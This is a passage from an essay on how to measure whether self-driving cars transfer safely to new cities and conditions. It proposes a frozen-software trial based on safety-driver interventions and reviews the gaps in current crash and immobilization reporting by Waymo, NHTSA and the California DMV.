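Human crash rates also vary widely around their average. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) summarises two studies of when and where people crash. People drive 1.5% of their miles between midnight and 4 am, but their crash rate in those hours is two to six times the average. On ordinary streets, drivers in Memphis have 8.4 times as many fatal crashes per mile as drivers in Boston. If a company moved from Boston to Memphis and its cars stayed as good relative to local drivers, its fatal crash rate would go up more than eightfold. Comparisons between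 domains should therefore measure self-driving cars against the human crash rate in each domain.

Waymo compared its driving over 127 million miles with human driving at the same times of day as well as in the same places, and it still had fewer crashes in every period. It estimated that it had avoided 359 injury crashes, 53% of them between 8 pm and 4 am. The same method could compare wet roads with dry ones, or cities where Waymo has just started driving with those where it has driven for longer, once it has driven enough miles.

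A company can also leave out a domain altogether because it has driven too few miles there. In its September 2025 release notes, Waymo (2025) excluded Atlanta and Mountain View for this reason, both from the comparison and from the total for all locations. The exclusion is statistically sound, but it removes the places that would show how well the system transfers.

### A trial with frozen software

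Crashes are too rare to measure transfer in a new domain within a reasonable time. Interventions by a safety driver and requests for remote help are much more common. A company and an independent body could use them in a trial like this:

1. The company freezes one version of its software, along with the sensors and the vehicle, and deposits a copy with the independent body.
2. The independent body chooses several domains that the company has never used for training or testing. It picks the routes at random from all the roads there. Both sides write down what they expect to happen.
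3. The cars drive those routes with safety drivers, and the same version drives comparable routes in a familiar city. The company reports every intervention and every request for remote help, including the answer and how long it took.
4. Engineers replay each intervention in simulation to estimate what the car would have done without it.
5. The company adapts the software in stages, records what each stage costs, and repeats the test in both the new domain and the familiar city.

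The domains should include several hard cities and at least one easy one, to check that the trial can detect good transfer. Munich would be a natural choice for a new country, since Waymo already plans to launch there. Minneapolis in January would test snow, and Pittsburgh would test local customs. Koopman's examples of these customs include chairs that residents leave in the street to reserve parking spaces, and the "Pittsburgh Left", in which a driver turns left in front of oncoming traffic as the light goes green.

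The trial does not need to be very large. Fifty cars that each drive 100 miles a day cover 100,000 miles in 20 days. If the software needs one intervention per 10,000 miles at home and one per 1,000 in the new domain, driving that distance in each would produce about 10 interventions at home and 100 in the new domain, which is enough to distinguish the two rates clearly.

The first result would not settle the dispute, however. This table shows how interventions per 10,000 miles might change as the company adds local data, using illustrative numbers:

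| Local miles in the training data | If the continuity view is right | If the separate-problem view is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2 | 8.5 |

Both views allow the failure rate to rise tenfold on the first day in a new domain. They disagree about how far a million miles of local driving will bring it down. If the rate levels off, the company should also try a new method on the same data to check whether the current method is the cause, because the domain might be hard for every method or the sensors might not detect what matters. If each improvement in the new domain makes driving in the familiar city worse, a single model of that kind may be unable to drive well in both, by the definition from learning theory.

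Engineers could test the many-solutions view separately by sorting the remaining failures into 40 kinds, training the software on 20 of them and testing it on the other 20. Suppose the software fails on 100 test scenes from each half before training, and on 20 of those from the trained half afterwards. If it still fails on 95 of the scenes from the other half, the fixes are narrow. If it fails on only 40, the two halves share a remedy, which is evidence against the many-solutions view. An independent body should divide the kinds at random, since a company could otherwise put near-duplicates in both halves.

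This design has some weaknesses. Safety drivers tend to take over early and prevent some situations from developing at all, which is Waymo's argument for learning from driverless miles. Simulation only partly corrects for that. A company could add a driverless stage where the supervised results are good enough, but not where the software fails, so the worst domains would always have the weakest evidence. The frozen version will also be out of date by the time anyone publishes the results, but repeating the trial every year in new domains would show whether each new version starts out better than the last on roads it has never seen.

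The effort of adapting to a new domain is harder to compare than interventions. A company would have to record new training miles, labelled examples, computing time, engineer-hours and mapping work, as well as the work of proving again that the car is safe. Fraunhofer IESE's *Cross-Domain Safety Analysis to Support ODD Expansion for Autonomous Systems* (2025) found no established method for describing domains in a form that safety engineers can use for this last task. The institute's researchers built a tool that links features of a domain to the safety requirements that depend on them. A company moving from Japan to Europe, for example, could see which requirements it needs to check again. The share of requirements that need rechecking would be a useful measure of how different two domains are. The institute sells help with such analyses, though, and gives no figures for how much work the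 tool saves.

A company would lose little time by freezing one software version on 50 cars while the rest of its fleet kept getting updates. The greater obstacle is commercial, because a bad result would be public and competitors could use it.

### Other explanations for a good or bad result

Companies usually choose easy places first. The cost of entry may rise even while the software is learning to generalise, because each new domain is harder than the last, or fall without any progress on harder cities, because the company keeps choosing similar ones. A measure of difficulty would help separate these effects. In *All Roads Are Not Created Equal*, Gupta (2020) urged developers to report how complex their roads are, including pedestrian density, weather and how often there is construction. He wrote that most leading developers already assess this internally. His proposal is sensible, though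 his company sold road data and he therefore had a reason to want such reports. A measure based on crashes by human drivers would be a start, although roads that are hard for people are not always hard for a neural network.

Companies often introduce new vehicles and sensors at about the same time as they enter new cities, as Waymo did in July 2026. If a new system does well in the Denver snow, the improvement could come from better training or from better radar. Testing old and new software on both old and new sensors in the same city would separate the two. If the new sensors cut interventions from 10 to 4 per 10,000 miles with the old software, while the new software cuts them only to 9 with the old sensors, the hardware accounts for most of the improvement. The two sides should also agree beforehand whether a new sensor counts as a new method. Otherwise both could claim the same result,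 with supporters of the continuity view calling the sensor ordinary engineering and supporters of the separate-problem view calling it a new approach.

A company that maps every lane in a new city before the trial has collected local data, even if it has not retrained its software. The trial should therefore test the cars both with and without that map, and report how much it cost to make.

Reporting also differs between companies and places. A cautious safety driver intervenes more often than a relaxed one, and some companies count events that others leave out. In San Francisco, according to the California State Assembly, much of the early information about stalled driverless cars came from emergency calls, and many people who saw one would not have thought to call. So a city with more witnesses can look like a harder domain. Using the same safety drivers in every domain and having outsiders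 review a sample of the recordings would reduce the problem.

### What companies and regulators publish now

| Data | Who has to provide it, or does so voluntarily | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | All companies, to NHTSA | Often the software version and whether the car was in its domain |
| Driverless miles | Waymo, by area; companies in California, to the state | Miles in snow, in rain and at night |
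| Cars that get stuck | Companies in California, to the state | Cars that drive on after remote help |
| Sudden braking | Companies testing in California, to the state | Cars in commercial service |
| Requests for remote help | Nobody | Everything |
| Work needed to enter a domain | Nobody | Everything |
| All failures, sorted by kind | Nobody | Everything except recalls and some investigations |

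Waymo provides the best public data. Anyone can download its miles by area, its list of crashes and its comparisons with human drivers. But it combines the data from all its software versions, arguing that splitting it further would leave too few miles for reliable statistics. That argument holds for serious crashes, but not for more common events such as interventions.

Federal rules require companies to report a serious enough crash, such as one that sets off an airbag, if the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it (NHTSA). In a report, companies may claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was inside its domain, and the description of what happened. Consumer Reports objects in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that these details may be critical. Someone would also need them to tell a failure in a new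 domain from a rare event in an old one, or to check whether a fix worked.

California changed its rules in April 2026. Companies with a commercial permit now have to report their miles and every "vehicle immobilization", with the first quarterly reports due by 30 September, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). For each immobilization, they have to report how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether other cars from the same company got stuck at the same time. The last detail would help researchers avoid counting one shared failure as many.

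The definition covers only cars that somebody has to retrieve or drive away, in person or remotely. A car that waits five minutes for a remote worker's answer and then continues by itself doesn't count. During the San Francisco power cut, fewer than 64 of the 1,593 long stops could have qualified, because the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of them. The state will therefore learn little about remote assistance, which all seven companies refused to quantify for Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

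The new reports replace California's disengagement reports, in which companies testing their cars had to disclose when a safety driver took over for safety reasons. The California DMV said that the new measures offer "a more precise picture of safety-relevant events", which is probably true for sudden braking and stuck cars. But a company now has to report a safety driver's intervention only if it follows a system failure, meaning a malfunction that keeps the software from driving reliably. If the software is working normally but chooses the wrong lane at a set of cones, the company may decide that the intervention doesn't have to be reported. Outsiders could then have less evidence than before about how well a system drives in a new place while it still has safety drivers.
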